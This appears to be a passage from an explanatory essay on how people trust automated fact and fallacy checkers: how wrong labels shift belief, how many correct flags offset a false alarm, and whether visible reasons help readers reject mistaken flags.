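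Participants nevertheless used the labels as a guide to truth. With labels present, they believed fewer of the claims that came with AI images, including true ones. They also believed more of the false claims that came with human-made images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than the group without labels.

Participants didn't stop relying on the labels when some were wrong. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* found no significant difference in overall discernment between the groups with correct and partly wrong labels, and no sign that labels affected people's confidence in their answers. Participants apparently could not tell when the system was making mistakes. In the group with partly wrong labels, 52.8% thought that some human-made images had been wrongly labelled, compared with 48.9% in the group whose labels were all correct.

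So the focus groups may have correctly predicted how people react to errors they notice, but not how few they would notice. The survey question may also have prompted suspicion by asking about mistakes directly. Either way, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a fallacy checker is accurate, because readers who can't recognise a sound appeal to a cardiologist can't report that the checker wrongly flagged it.

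### Losing and regaining trust

A single false alarm can take several correct flags to offset. Suppose the manager judges the checker by the share of its past flags that were right, and 8 of 10 were. One more false alarm lowers that share from 80% to 73%, and the checker then needs four correct flags in a row to return to 80% (12 of 15).

In general, if a reader's estimate of the precision is p, the number of correct flags needed to make up for one false alarm is

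p / (1 − p).

A reader who estimates that 50% of a checker's flags are correct should expect one correct flag for every wrong one. At an estimate of 90% the reader should expect nine, and at 95%, 19. A checker whose precision matches the estimate produces this many on average, so trust should stay level. Trust should fall if the checker is less precise than the reader expected.

Trust can also fall when the checker is as good as expected, if false alarms are easier to recognise than correct flags. Suppose a checker raises 80 correct flags and 20 false alarms. If the manager recognises all the false alarms but can confirm only half of the correct flags, the checker appears to be right on 40 of the 60 flags the manager could judge, or 67%, when it was actually right on 80% of all flags. A manager may even mistake a correct flag for a false alarm when the error is subtle, as one of the developers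 of OpenAI's code reviewer once did.

The calculation assumes that people give each flag equal weight, but they may react more strongly to errors by software than to errors by people. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* reviews earlier research in which people lost confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human forecaster after seeing the same wrong prediction. It also cites research showing that trust can change as people become familiar with a system, so a first reaction may not last.

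The experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that trust also needs feedback to recover. A manager who has stopped opening flags gets no feedback and may never find out that a new version of the checker is better. The alarm experiment can't show whether this happens, since each aid's error rate stayed the same throughout. To test it, researchers could give people a poor checker, improve it halfway through, tell only some of them, and record how long each group takes to start using its flags again.

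Developers could review a sample of flags themselves and publish how many of each kind were right. Without separate figures, a manager who distrusts fallacy flags after the mistake on step 1 might start ignoring every kind of flag. The figures would give that manager a reason to keep reading fact-check warnings, if those had a better record.

### Whether a visible reason helps

An explanation beside a flag could help the reader see that the flag is wrong, or it could make the wrong flag more convincing. ChatGPT's assessments in the headline experiment included written explanations, and the wrong ones still lowered belief by 12.75 points, so an explanation isn't enough to protect readers. But no group saw the verdicts without the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped or hurt.

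Students in the alarm experiment rejected 65% of false alarms, and reviewers working with CriticGPT deleted many of its invented bugs. Both groups could inspect what the warning was about, either the gauge or the code. The headline readers had only the headline, a sentence or two from the story, a picture and ChatGPT's judgment. This contrast somewhat strengthens the case for showing evidence beside a flag, but the tasks and participants differed in many other ways.

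Some wrong reasons are much easier to reject than others. If the false flag on step 1 claims that "the source has no medical training", the manager can reject it because the memo calls her a qualified cardiologist. "This relies on the source's status instead of evidence" is harder to reject because the memo does rely on her status, though legitimately. A checker is likely to produce this second kind of reason when it recognises an argumentation scheme but misjudges how the argument uses it.

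Quoted evidence can mislead in the same way. Suppose the memo correctly gives the number of patients as 40, but the checker finds a different trial of the same test, which had 400. A flag quoting that trial's report would look like proof that the memo is wrong. If the flag also showed the trial's name and date, the manager could notice that the checker had the wrong one.
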